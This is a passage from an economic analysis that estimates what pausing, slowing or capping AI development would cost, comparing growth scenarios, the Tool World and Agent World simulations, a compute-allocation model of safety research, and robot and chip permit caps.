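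Sceptics reply that research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the work. Drug researchers, for example, still have to run clinical trials. Korinek and colleagues find that even in their extreme scenario, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. They regard this as a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

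Financial and political obstacles could also slow AI without a pause. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever more compute. They also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An estimate that assumes unhindered growth would count losses that these obstacles would have caused anyway as costs of a pause.

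In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors were using AI, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. But the forecasts of explosive growth mostly concern later years, so weak effects in 2026 are only modest evidence against them.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues represent most of these disagreements in one model. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work. From that starting point, they model three scenarios to 2030.

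| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
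| GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32 percent |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The first three rows largely determine the gain in productivity. In the extreme scenario, AI does 50 percent × 60 percent, or 30 percent, of all tasks. Multiplying this by labour's 60 percent share of income and by the gain on each task (0.8, in logarithms) gives a rise in productivity of about 14 percent. GDP rises further, to 32 percent above the no-AI path, chiefly because firms install more capital. If capital arrived much more slowly, GDP would be 21 percent above that path. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the usual return, it would be 43 percent above.

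The model stops at 2030 mainly because it covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say current data cannot rule out any of them. The scenarios differ little before 2028.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. The survey measures public expectations and is weak evidence of what AI will do, but it shows that the public is uncertain as well as economists.

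These scenarios give a first idea of what a restriction might cost. If a restriction held the economy to the modest path when it would otherwise have followed the substantial path, GDP in 2030 would be about 6 percent lower (1.016/1.083). If the economy would otherwise have followed the extreme path, GDP would be about 23 percent lower. That loss would also be growing quickly, since in 2030 the extreme economy is expanding by 15.4 percent a year and the modest one by 2.4 percent. After one more year at those rates, the loss would be about 32 percent.

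### Why a gap between scenarios is not the effect of a policy

The 23 percent figure comes from comparing two scenarios that differ in more than the pace of AI progress. In the modest scenario, AI improves slowly, firms are slow to adopt it, and people keep doing more of the work alongside it. A pause on frontier training would directly change only the pace of improvement, and firms could go on adopting the models they already had.

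If a halt fixed AI at the extreme scenario's mid-2026 values, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and would make people 57 percent more productive at them. Assuming firms still came to use it for 60 percent of that work, as they would have without the halt, the model's equations for output put GDP in 2030 about 8 percent above the no-AI path, before any loss from extra unemployment. Existing AI models would then supply about a quarter of the gain that AI brings in the extreme scenario, and the loss from the halt would be about 18 percent instead of 23.

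The true figure could be higher or lower. A pause might also discourage investment in data centres and slow adoption. But AI models can probably do more than people used them for in mid-2026, so the gains still possible under a freeze might be larger than this calculation assumes. The same caution applies to RAND's comparison of assistive AI with more autonomous systems.

Growth might also follow the modest path without any restriction, because AI turned out to be less useful than its developers hope. In that case, a pause would cost very little. Anyone who estimates the cost of a pause by subtracting the modest scenario from the extreme one assumes that AI is extremely powerful and that the pause removes nearly all of its benefits.

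### What a year's delay costs under each forecast

To make the forecasts easier to compare, the table applies the delay rule only to AI's contribution and assumes the rest of the economy still grows at 2 percent. It also treats a gain in productivity as an equal gain in output.

| Forecast | Effect of AI or growth rate | Output lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.71 percent higher after ten years | 0.07 percent |
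| Jones and Tonetti, as Coey reports them | Output 4 percent higher by 2040 | 0.3 percent |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Growth of 2.4 percent in 2030 | 0.4 percent |
| OECD | About 0.5 points a year | 0.5 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | 1.4 percent |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 | 3 percent |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | Growth of 13 percent in 2040 | 10 percent |
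| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Growth of 15.4 percent in 2030 | 12 percent |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 | At least 22 percent |

The highest figure is about 300 times the lowest. Plausible disagreements about the length of a pause or the speed of recovery matter less than this difference.

Each loss applies to the year in which the economy is growing at the stated rate, so a government that judged a delay by its first few years could miss most of the cost.

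### When the present value has no limit

Fast growth also makes the losses harder to add up. If a delay causes a level loss of share *s*, the present value of the loss in year *t* is *s* × *Y* × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))^*t*, where *Y* is current output, *g* is the growth rate and *r* is the discount rate. The total over all years is finite if *g* is below *r*, but grows without limit if *g* stays above *r*.

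In the extreme scenario, output grows by 15.4 percent a year in 2030, while capital earns a net return of 8.3 percent, a natural choice of discount rate. If both rates continued, a one-year delay would cost 1.7 years of current output over the first ten years, 4.8 over 20 years and 43 over 50. With no end date, a one-day delay and a ten-year delay would both have an infinite cost, so the total would be useless for choosing between policies.

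The simplest remedy is to stop counting at some date, as Gan does after five years, but the total then depends heavily on the date chosen.

It is better to assume that growth eventually slows. If growth runs at 15.4 percent for 20 years and then returns to 2 percent, an economy that starts a year late still has one fast year left when the undelayed economy slows, so it catches up completely. The delay then costs 4.8 years of current output, no matter how many later years are counted. Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to expect such a slowdown. Feedback strong enough to speed up progress today may weaken as algorithms approach their limits or other inputs run short.

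Modellers can also let the discount rate rise with growth, because people value an extra dollar less if they expect to be much richer when they receive it. A common formula is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *ρ* measures impatience and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *θ* is at least one and *ρ* is above zero, the discount rate exceeds the growth rate and the total is finite. Korinek and colleagues leave this link out of their present model, but they expect that adding it could raise the return on capital substantially.

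The result depends heavily on *θ*. With impatience of 1 percent and growth of 15.4 percent forever, a one-year delay costs about 13 years of current output if *θ* is one and 0.8 years if *θ* is two. Charles Jones uses the same parameter when he weighs faster growth against existential risk.

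## Output lost if AI is kept to assistive tools

A government could let AI keep improving but forbid it to replace people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, estimated the cost of such a cap on capability by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do the work of employees and researchers by themselves, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow. Sytsma chose these as extremes and expects the real economy to fall between them.

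### How the two economies work

Both economies use a version of the standard growth model, with slightly different exponents from those given earlier:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*AH*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A*(*H* + *ωN*))^0.65

*Y*, *K* and *A* are again output, capital and ideas. *H* is the number of human workers, *N* the number of agents, and *ω* the number of human workers one agent can replace. People and agents are perfect substitutes in Agent World, so a firm that cannot hire can run more agents. Doubling the combined workforce raises output by 57 percent even if capital and ideas stay the same.

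The number of agents depends on compute. Agent World spends a fixed share of its output on chips. The price of compute falls 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much compute in 2045 as in 2025. Higher output also pays for more compute, as in the GATE model. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, agents can help replicate themselves, and each unit of compute supports more of them as prices fall.

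Each year's research adds to the stock of ideas, *A*, in proportion to *R* × *A*^0.45, where *R* is research effort. Doubling the stock lowers its percentage growth rate by about 30 percent if research effort stays the same. In Tool World, tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher counts as 1 to 20 human researchers.

In Tool World, AI tools raise output only by helping researchers, who make up about 0.5 percent of the workforce in 2025. The production equation has no term for tools, so output does not rise when an accountant or a nurse works faster with AI.

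### Inputs without evidence

Sytsma simulated the two economies 1,000 times, each time drawing a new combination of values for the uncertain inputs. He also graded the evidence for each input.

| Input | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP spent on compute | 0.3 to 10 percent | Limited evidence |
| Gain in a researcher's productivity from tools | 10 to 90 percent | Limited evidence |
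| Human workers that one agent replaces | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper compute | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of AI researchers on the exponent of *A* | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

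To find out which inputs matter most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the gap in growth between the two economies, then shuffled each input in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. The number of agents per unit of compute mattered most, but the share of GDP spent on compute and the productivity of AI researchers were also important. There is no direct evidence for the number of agents per unit of compute or the productivity of AI researchers, and the range for compute spending runs from today's spending on cloud computing to something like a wartime mobilisation.

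The range for the most important input, how efficiently agents use compute, also looks too low by Sytsma's own benchmark. He assumes the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A computer of that speed uses one petaflop-day of compute if it runs for 24 hours, and would average about a quarter of that per day if it ran only for a full-time employee's hours. The most efficient agents in the simulations need 100 petaflop-days and the least efficient need 100,000. If the brain is a good guide, the simulations have far too few agents for their compute and may understate growth.

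Sytsma chose the ranges by judgement, so an outcome that occurs in a tenth of the runs does not have a 10 percent chance of happening. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected probabilities from economists, who gave a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance.

### The average run and the typical run

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World |
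|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 | |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 | 3.55 |

In Sytsma's main result, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average and ends up about 3.6 times as large. The gap is much smaller in a typical run. An economy growing at the median rate of 4.6 percent for 20 years ends up only 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2 percent.

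A few extreme runs account for most of the difference. In some simulations, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average ratio of 1,000 runs. If 95 percent of runs had a ratio of 1.65, the other 5 percent would need to average about 40 to produce a mean of 3.55. The model's assumptions are also least plausible in those fast runs. Some have thousands of agents for every person, and the model doesn't explicitly limit the electricity available to run them.

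At the other extreme, Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, by 0.1 percentage points a year on average. In these runs, agents are inefficient and compute is scarce. The result may also be a by-product of the equations, because human researchers in Agent World get no productivity gain from tools. In a real economy, firms with inefficient agents could still use them as assistants.

Sytsma also finds a sharp threshold in the share of researchers who are agents. By 2045, Agent World's annual growth rate exceeds Tool World's by more than 25 percentage points if agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, but only slightly if they make up less than a quarter. He suggests that partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the gains.

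Sytsma's runs with few AI researchers do not show the cost of a policy that limits the share of AI researchers. In most of these runs, agents are expensive or not very productive, which would hold back the rest of the economy too. To find the cost of the policy, Sytsma would have to limit AI researchers in runs where agents are cheap and leave other firms free to use them.

Even the median gap may be too large for the first decade or two, because Sytsma assumes that workers displaced by AI immediately find other productive work. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) suggests that AI may take time to change the economy. The weak-link argument also applies if some tasks still need people.

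### The price of doing without agents until 2045

Sytsma expresses the gap as a cost by estimating how much extra benefit, such as safety or stability, Tool World would need to provide to be as good as Agent World. He first adds up each run's output from 2025 to 2045 at a discount rate of 8 percent. He then calculates the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total that a planner would accept in place of the uncertain outcomes. The more risk-averse the planner is, the less the very rich outcomes count.

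| Coefficient of risk aversion | Gain Tool World would need | The same gain in years of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 percent | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21 percent | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18 percent | 2.2 |
| 5 | 14 percent | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. At an 8 percent discount rate, 20 years of Tool World's output are worth about 12.3 years of current GDP, and 23 percent of that is about 2.8 years.

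These gains are small compared with a 3.55-fold difference in GDP because most of the difference comes late. Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead in most runs, and at an 8 percent discount rate, a dollar of output in 2045 is worth 21 cents today. If growth is steady at the two median growth rates, the gap is worth about 2.75 years of current GDP when discounted at 8 percent and 5 years at the 3 percent that Gan uses.

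A more cautious planner would demand less compensation for giving up agents because the only risk in these simulations is that agents turn out to be less useful than hoped. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved safety and control, so no run contains a catastrophe, and his figures give only the benefits that a safety policy would have to match.

Sytsma also values output as though people consumed all of it. Agent World spends up to 10 percent of its GDP on compute, and if Tool World bought fewer chips, consumers would gain less from Agent World than the table suggests.

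The table assumes the restriction lasts for the whole 20 years, so its figures would greatly overstate the cost of a short pause and are too low for a permanent cap. When Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045, the required gain rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP. That calculation doesn't work in the fastest runs, where growth exceeds the discount rate.

The model also contains only one economy. A country that banned agents while its rivals used them might lose markets and influence as well as output. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AI could become lasting economic dominance.

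### The price of a one-year delay

Sytsma's second calculation comes closer to the cost of a pause. He estimates the value of moving the takeoff year forward by one year, which should roughly equal the cost of delaying it by one. For each Agent World run, he adds up the year-to-year increases in output, starting just before takeoff and discounted at a chosen rate. The middle three columns below show his results in years of 2025 GDP. The last column shows the result of the same formula for an economy that grows 2 percent a year without AI, with the takeoff year set at 2028.

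| Discount rate | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | 2 percent growth, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.27 |
| 8 percent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| 12 percent | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.15 |

Sytsma concludes from the median at 8 percent that each month is worth about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

The last column shows that this method, like the simple delay rule, counts growth unrelated to AI. This ordinary growth makes up about a third of the median at 8 percent and essentially all of the figure at the 5th percentile.

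The takeoff year itself has little effect in the model. In Sytsma's example formula, the number of agents per unit of compute after takeoff depends on how far the price of compute has fallen since 2025, and that price keeps falling whether or not takeoff has happened. If takeoff came in 2029 instead of 2028, there would be 5 to 39 percent fewer agents in 2028, but by 2029 the number per unit of compute would be the same as if takeoff had come a year earlier. Most of the loss would therefore be one year's output from the missing agents. In Sytsma's own test of the inputs, the takeoff year also explained little of the gap in growth.

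A pause on frontier development would probably delay more than self-replication. If it delayed everything agents add to growth by a year, an economy on the median path would lose about 2.5 percent of output in each later year. Discounted at 8 percent, the losses through the mid-2040s total about 35 percent of current annual GDP, or about 3 percent for each month of delay. That is a more reasonable central figure than 5 percent, though both depend on the same speculative inputs.

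Sytsma also divides 1.2 years of GDP by 5 percent a month and concludes that safety measures causing a delay of about 24 months or more would exceed the threshold that justifies Tool World. But a two-year delay should cost much less than losing agents for 20 years. The two costs are equal only because the 1.2-year figure is for a very risk-averse planner, while the 5 percent figure comes from the median run.

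### How much tools could add

Tool World's GDP in 2045 is only 3 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by about half that amount in a quarter of the time, and half of AI's work still involves a person.

Agent World's advantage over Tool World would be smaller if tools helped all workers. Suppose tools added 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, as much as Goldman Sachs expects from AI as a whole, and Agent World gained nothing from them. Tool World would then grow 3.3 percent a year, and the median Agent World would be 1.28 times as large as Tool World in 2045 instead of 1.65 times. This assumption is generous to Tool World, because some of Goldman's 1.5 points would come from automation that Tool World forbids. But Sytsma's 0.2 points are close to the lowest estimates economists have made for AI of any kind.

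Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that tool AI can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, cleaner energy and fewer road deaths. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at essentially all cognitive work, adds little to this for now and would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

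Tegmark's definition of a tool covers many systems that Sytsma would count as agents. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a machine-written summary of a talk Tegmark gave in 2025, a tool can have one or two of three properties: expertise in a field, generality and autonomy. A self-driving car is therefore a tool, although it replaces a driver. Tegmark's restriction would cost less than Sytsma's because it allows this kind of automation. It could also end sooner, since he would let companies sell AGI once they showed it was safe, much as drug companies must do with a new medicine. He does not estimate the output lost in the meantime.

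The best-known argument against relying on tools comes from Gwern, an independent writer on AI, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. When a person has to approve every action, the person limits how fast the work gets done. If a human check takes up half the time of a stock trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of trading. The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the teams' games.

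Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so it should never be worse than one if it learns when to do that. Gwern concludes that an economy of tools is unstable, because anyone who switches to agents will outcompete those who do not. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler argued instead that narrow tools would outcompete agents economically despite the agents' advantages.

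Companies are behaving as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and because doing so makes business sense. Tegmark accepts much of this. In a July 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he called passive chatbots "so yesterday" and said the biggest profits were in replacing workers. A ban on agents would now take away products that people already use. Sytsma's comparison, which starts in 2025, does not count this loss as a separate cost.

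The profits from replacing workers can be much larger than the gain in output. If an agent costing $50,000 a year replaces an employee paid $60,000 and produces the same work, the firm saves $10,000. Total output rises only if the employee finds other productive work. A ban on the agent would then cost society the value of that new work, minus the cost of running the agent.

Gwern's bottleneck argument is also consistent with large gains from tools. If checking an AI's work takes a fifth of the time the job used to take, one person can do five times as much. An agent that needed no checking could do more. But even if fivefold gains were possible in only a tenth of the economy's work, tools would probably add more than the 3 percent Sytsma allows them.

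## The cost of slowing down instead of stopping

A government could make companies develop AI agents more slowly without banning the agents. Gan estimates the cost by counting the AI services that customers lose while a company moves compute into safety research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments cap the number of chips and robots, and firms trade permits to own them. The price of a permit gives some idea of what the cap costs.

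### How a company divides its compute

Gan models one company during the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Without restrictions, this takes 18 months, and the company uses half of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its compute doubles every six months under every policy. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Better models also speed up research, so by the end the same chips produce research ten times as fast as at the start. The company makes the second half of its capability gains in the last three months.

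The value of AI services in a given month is

value = √(quality × customers' share × total compute)

Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The value customers get from compute grows with its square root, so doubling their compute raises that value by only 41 percent. Gan calculates a policy's cost by adding up the discounted monthly values over two or five years and comparing the total with an unrestricted company's.

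### Why waiting frees up compute

After a year's wait, the company has four times as many chips, so it can do as much capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute as it would have done with 50 percent a year earlier. This frees 37.5 percent of its compute for safety research or for customers. The same is true in every later month, so the company can repeat its original research path exactly, one year late.

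The share of compute needed to repeat the path is 50 percent divided by the factor by which compute grows during the wait. If compute only tripled in a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's spending, that share would be 17 percent. If compute quadrupled each year for two years, it would be 3 percent.

Gan uses this to look for policies that meet two conditions. The policy may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. The combined risk of catastrophe from the three leading companies, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, may never exceed about 5 percent a month.

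Whether a policy can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates this productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgement that limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. At this fitted value, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, devoting all compute to safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

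Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit. To meet the limit, the company must halve the risk nearly six times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet the risk limit without exceeding the permitted delay.

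### What each policy costs and how much risk it leaves

The strictest policy, safety-first, begins with a year of safety research alone. Under it, customers lose 13 percent of five-year service value and all of two-year value. Both promises hold as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity. Under Gan's equations, the full-speed risk at the lower productivity is about 88 percent.

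If the government can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, it can choose a much cheaper policy. The company then works exclusively on safety for only 7.5 months. While it repeats its old path, it gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years, and about half of the value over two years.

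The table compares these policies with others, all at the fitted productivity.

| Policy | Service value lost over 5 years | Service value lost over 2 years | Risk of catastrophe | Keeps the monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75 percent | No |
| A year of safety research, then spare compute to safety | 13 percent | All | 2 percent | Yes |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare compute to safety and customers | 4.1 percent | 52 percent | 8 percent | Yes |
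| A year of safety research, then spare compute to customers | 4.7 percent | 51 percent | 9 percent | No |
| A year's pause with research compute moved to safety, then spare compute to customers | 3.6 percent | 36 percent | 15 percent | No |
| A year's pause with all compute serving customers, then spare compute to customers | 3.0 percent | 28 percent | 57 percent | No |
| Steady slowdown with 8 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety and 67 percent for customers | 3.4 percent | 31 percent | 16 percent | No |

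The service losses in the last three rows, and the risks in the last two, come from applying Gan's equations to those policies.

Under both the steady slowdown and the safety pause (the fifth policy in the table), the takeoff period ends a year late. The two policies cost about the same and leave about the same risk. Most of the cost comes from better models arriving late, and the five-year total changes little whether the company stops for a year or spreads the delay over 30 months.

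In month 18 of the 7.5-month policy, most of the lost value comes from late models. Customers get 39 percent of the company's compute instead of 45 percent, which alone would lower the value of their services by 7 percent. But model quality has risen only 1.7-fold since the start, compared with tenfold at full speed. Together, the lower compute share and lower quality leave customers with 38 percent of the value they would have had at full speed.

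How the company uses its compute during a pause matters far more for safety than for customers. By Gan's equations, if the company used its research compute for safety during a one-year pause instead of giving it to customers, customers would lose another 0.6 percent of five-year value, and the remaining risk would fall from 57 percent to 15 percent. This result depends on the productivity of safety research being close to the fitted value.

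The strictest policy is much more expensive than a slightly less strict one. If the government could rule out a productivity below 71 percent of the fitted value, instead of 69 percent, the company could give customers about 9 percent of its compute while repeating the old path. The five-year loss would then fall from 13 percent to about 10 percent. This is because the value of compute to customers grows with the square root of the amount they get, so the first few chips are worth far more to them than later ones.

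### What the low costs depend on

The percentage lost is smaller over longer periods, because every policy has caught up by month 30. The strictest policy loses 62 percent of service value over three years and 27 percent over four. Over ten years, it would lose only 0.4 percent, but compute would have to grow a millionfold in that time.

The most important assumption is that compute keeps growing during the year-long safety pause. If the stock of chips instead stayed constant during the pause and then grew as before, the company would have a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had in every later year, so its services would be worth half as much. The pause would then cost about 53 percent of five-year service value instead of 3.6 percent.

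It is hard to see how a company could keep buying chips under the strictest policy. The company's compute has to grow 32-fold during the 30 months when it serves no customers, so investors or the government would have to pay for all of it. Policies that let the company keep serving customers are more plausible in this respect, so their low estimated costs are easier to believe.

Gan counts only the value of AI services in the month when customers use them. If a drug company uses AI to find a medicine, the benefits last for decades, but Gan's total leaves out the loss from delaying them by a year. Losses to the rest of the economy could therefore be much larger than the loss of AI services.

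The length of the takeoff period, the 75 percent risk and the productivity of safety research are all based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, and the government tightened the monthly limit in proportion, the 7.5-month policy would still cost 4.1 percent of five-year services but would reduce the risk by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

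A limit on risk also makes the length of the delay hard to predict. A company that slows down just enough to stay under Gan's monthly limit finishes 12 months late if safety research is as productive as the fitted estimate, 25 months late if it is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of compute make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, the steady slowdown would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer running each dangerous model.

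### A cap on chips and robots

A cap on chips or robots fixes the amount of equipment in use and lets its price vary. Governments have limited air pollution this way by issuing permits for the amount they will allow and letting firms trade them. If a warehouse would gain $300,000 from one more robot and a farm would gain $150,000, the warehouse outbids the farm for the permit. Robots therefore go where they are worth most to their owners, so the cap costs less than one that shares them out by lottery.

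The main scenario in *AI 2040*, called Plan A, uses such permits. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they resume making AI more capable in January 2030 under joint limits. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, and wait until 2040 to build superintelligence. During the 2030s, AI and robots take over most jobs, inside economic zones that both countries can monitor.

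In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a post on his Bayesian Investor blog, Peter McCluskey quotes the limits on robots and compute in the Plan A scenario. Production of robots and compute may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Firms want many more, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

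One purpose of the limits is to keep either country from outgrowing the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing 150 percent a year and a Chinese one growing 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and the United States could easily overpower China.

Even with the limits, growth is very fast. Rodriguez and Cox report growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and McCluskey puts American growth at slightly over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year, and would have risen more without the limits.

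The standard growth model helps explain how a capped economy could grow so fast. With capital's usual exponent of 0.4, quadrupling capital raises output by 74 percent, even with no more workers or ideas. Robots also do the work of people, so quadrupling the number of robots could raise output further. The cap is strict only compared with what robot factories could otherwise produce.

Plan A can therefore make people very rich and still cost a great deal. If output grew 85 percent a year with the cap and 150 percent without it, then after three years capped output would be more than six times its starting level but 59 percent lower than it would have been without the cap. The cost of the cap is that 59 percent shortfall, though which figure matters more to voters is a political question.

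Many economists would reject both growth rates. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. If they are right, American firms would probably want far fewer than 80 million robots in 2032, so the permits would be worth almost nothing and the cap would have almost no economic cost. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, since a cap restricts the economy only if AI and robots turn out to be as useful as their developers hope.

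### What a permit price measures

The price of a permit equals the value of one more robot to the last firm willing to buy the permit, minus the cost of building and running the robot. If the government allowed one extra robot in 2032, the gain would be about $200,000. The gain per robot would shrink over the next 100 million robots, because firms would put them to less and less valuable uses. Without a cap, firms would keep adding robots until another one was not worth its cost, and the permit price would be zero.

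The total loss therefore depends on the price and on how many robots the cap prevents. The table assumes that the value of each extra robot falls in a straight line from $200,000 to zero, so the prevented robots are worth $100,000 each on average.

| Robots American firms would own without the cap | Robots prevented | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 million | $2 trillion |
| 160 million | 80 million | $8 trillion |
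| 800 million | 720 million | $72 trillion |

The permit price is $200,000 in all three cases, but the loss in the third is 36 times the loss in the first. To estimate the loss, an economist would need to know how demand for robots changes with their price. The government could begin to measure this by raising the cap by a known amount and observing how far the permit price falls.

At $200,000 per robot, the permits for 80 million robots are worth $16 trillion. Robot owners pay this money to the government or to other permit holders, so it is a transfer rather than the cost of the cap. In Plan A, the proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. Sixteen trillion dollars would give each of about 350 million Americans $46,000, close to the $45,000 dividend that McCluskey reports for 2032. Astral Codex Ten instead has the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting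 for extreme deflation.

The dividend could make the cap much easier to sustain, although it does not replace the output that the cap prevents. McCluskey thinks a near-total halt would probably be less politically stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly. Under Plan A, the government can pay people for accepting the restriction while they lose their jobs, and only 8 percent of Americans still have a job by 2036–37.

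Those job losses are also one reason a permit price can exceed the gain to society. As with AI agents, a firm will pay for a permit to avoid paying a worker's wage, even if the worker finds nothing else to do and total output stays the same. But the price of a single permit leaves out compound growth. One extra robot this year does not raise next year's limit, but a looser cap in every year would let robots build more factories, which would build more robots.

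How to interpret the price also depends on how long the permit lasts. A $200,000 price for a one-year permit means that a robot brings in $200,000 that year beyond its costs. If the permit never expires, the same price covers every future year, so the cost for any one year is only part of it.

### Is $200,000 too low?

McCluskey expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly. He thinks that, on Plan A's assumptions, a permit should cost more than $200,000. He gives no figure of his own.

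A rough calculation supports him. A robot that works 160 hours a week works as many hours as four full-time employees. If each employee's work is worth $50,000 a year, the robot earns its owner $200,000 a year before repairs and electricity. A firm that could keep the robot and its permit for several years, earning that much each year, would pay far more than $200,000 for the permit.

However, those earnings might not last. If the number of robots quadrupled each year, the 80 million in 2032 would become almost 1.3 billion by 2034, nearly four for every American. Each robot would then do less valuable work, and wages for the jobs it replaced would probably fall. Interest rates would also be very high in an economy growing 80 percent a year, so firms would pay little in 2032 for what a robot might earn later. A price of $200,000 is plausible if buyers expect only a year or so of high earnings.

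McCluskey also thinks Plan A's growth figures are too high. He expects growth of 30 to 60 percent a year under the restrictions governments are likely to adopt by default, which he thinks will be weaker than Plan A's. Slower growth would probably reduce demand for robots and lower the permit price, so his objection to the price holds only if the rest of Plan A is right.

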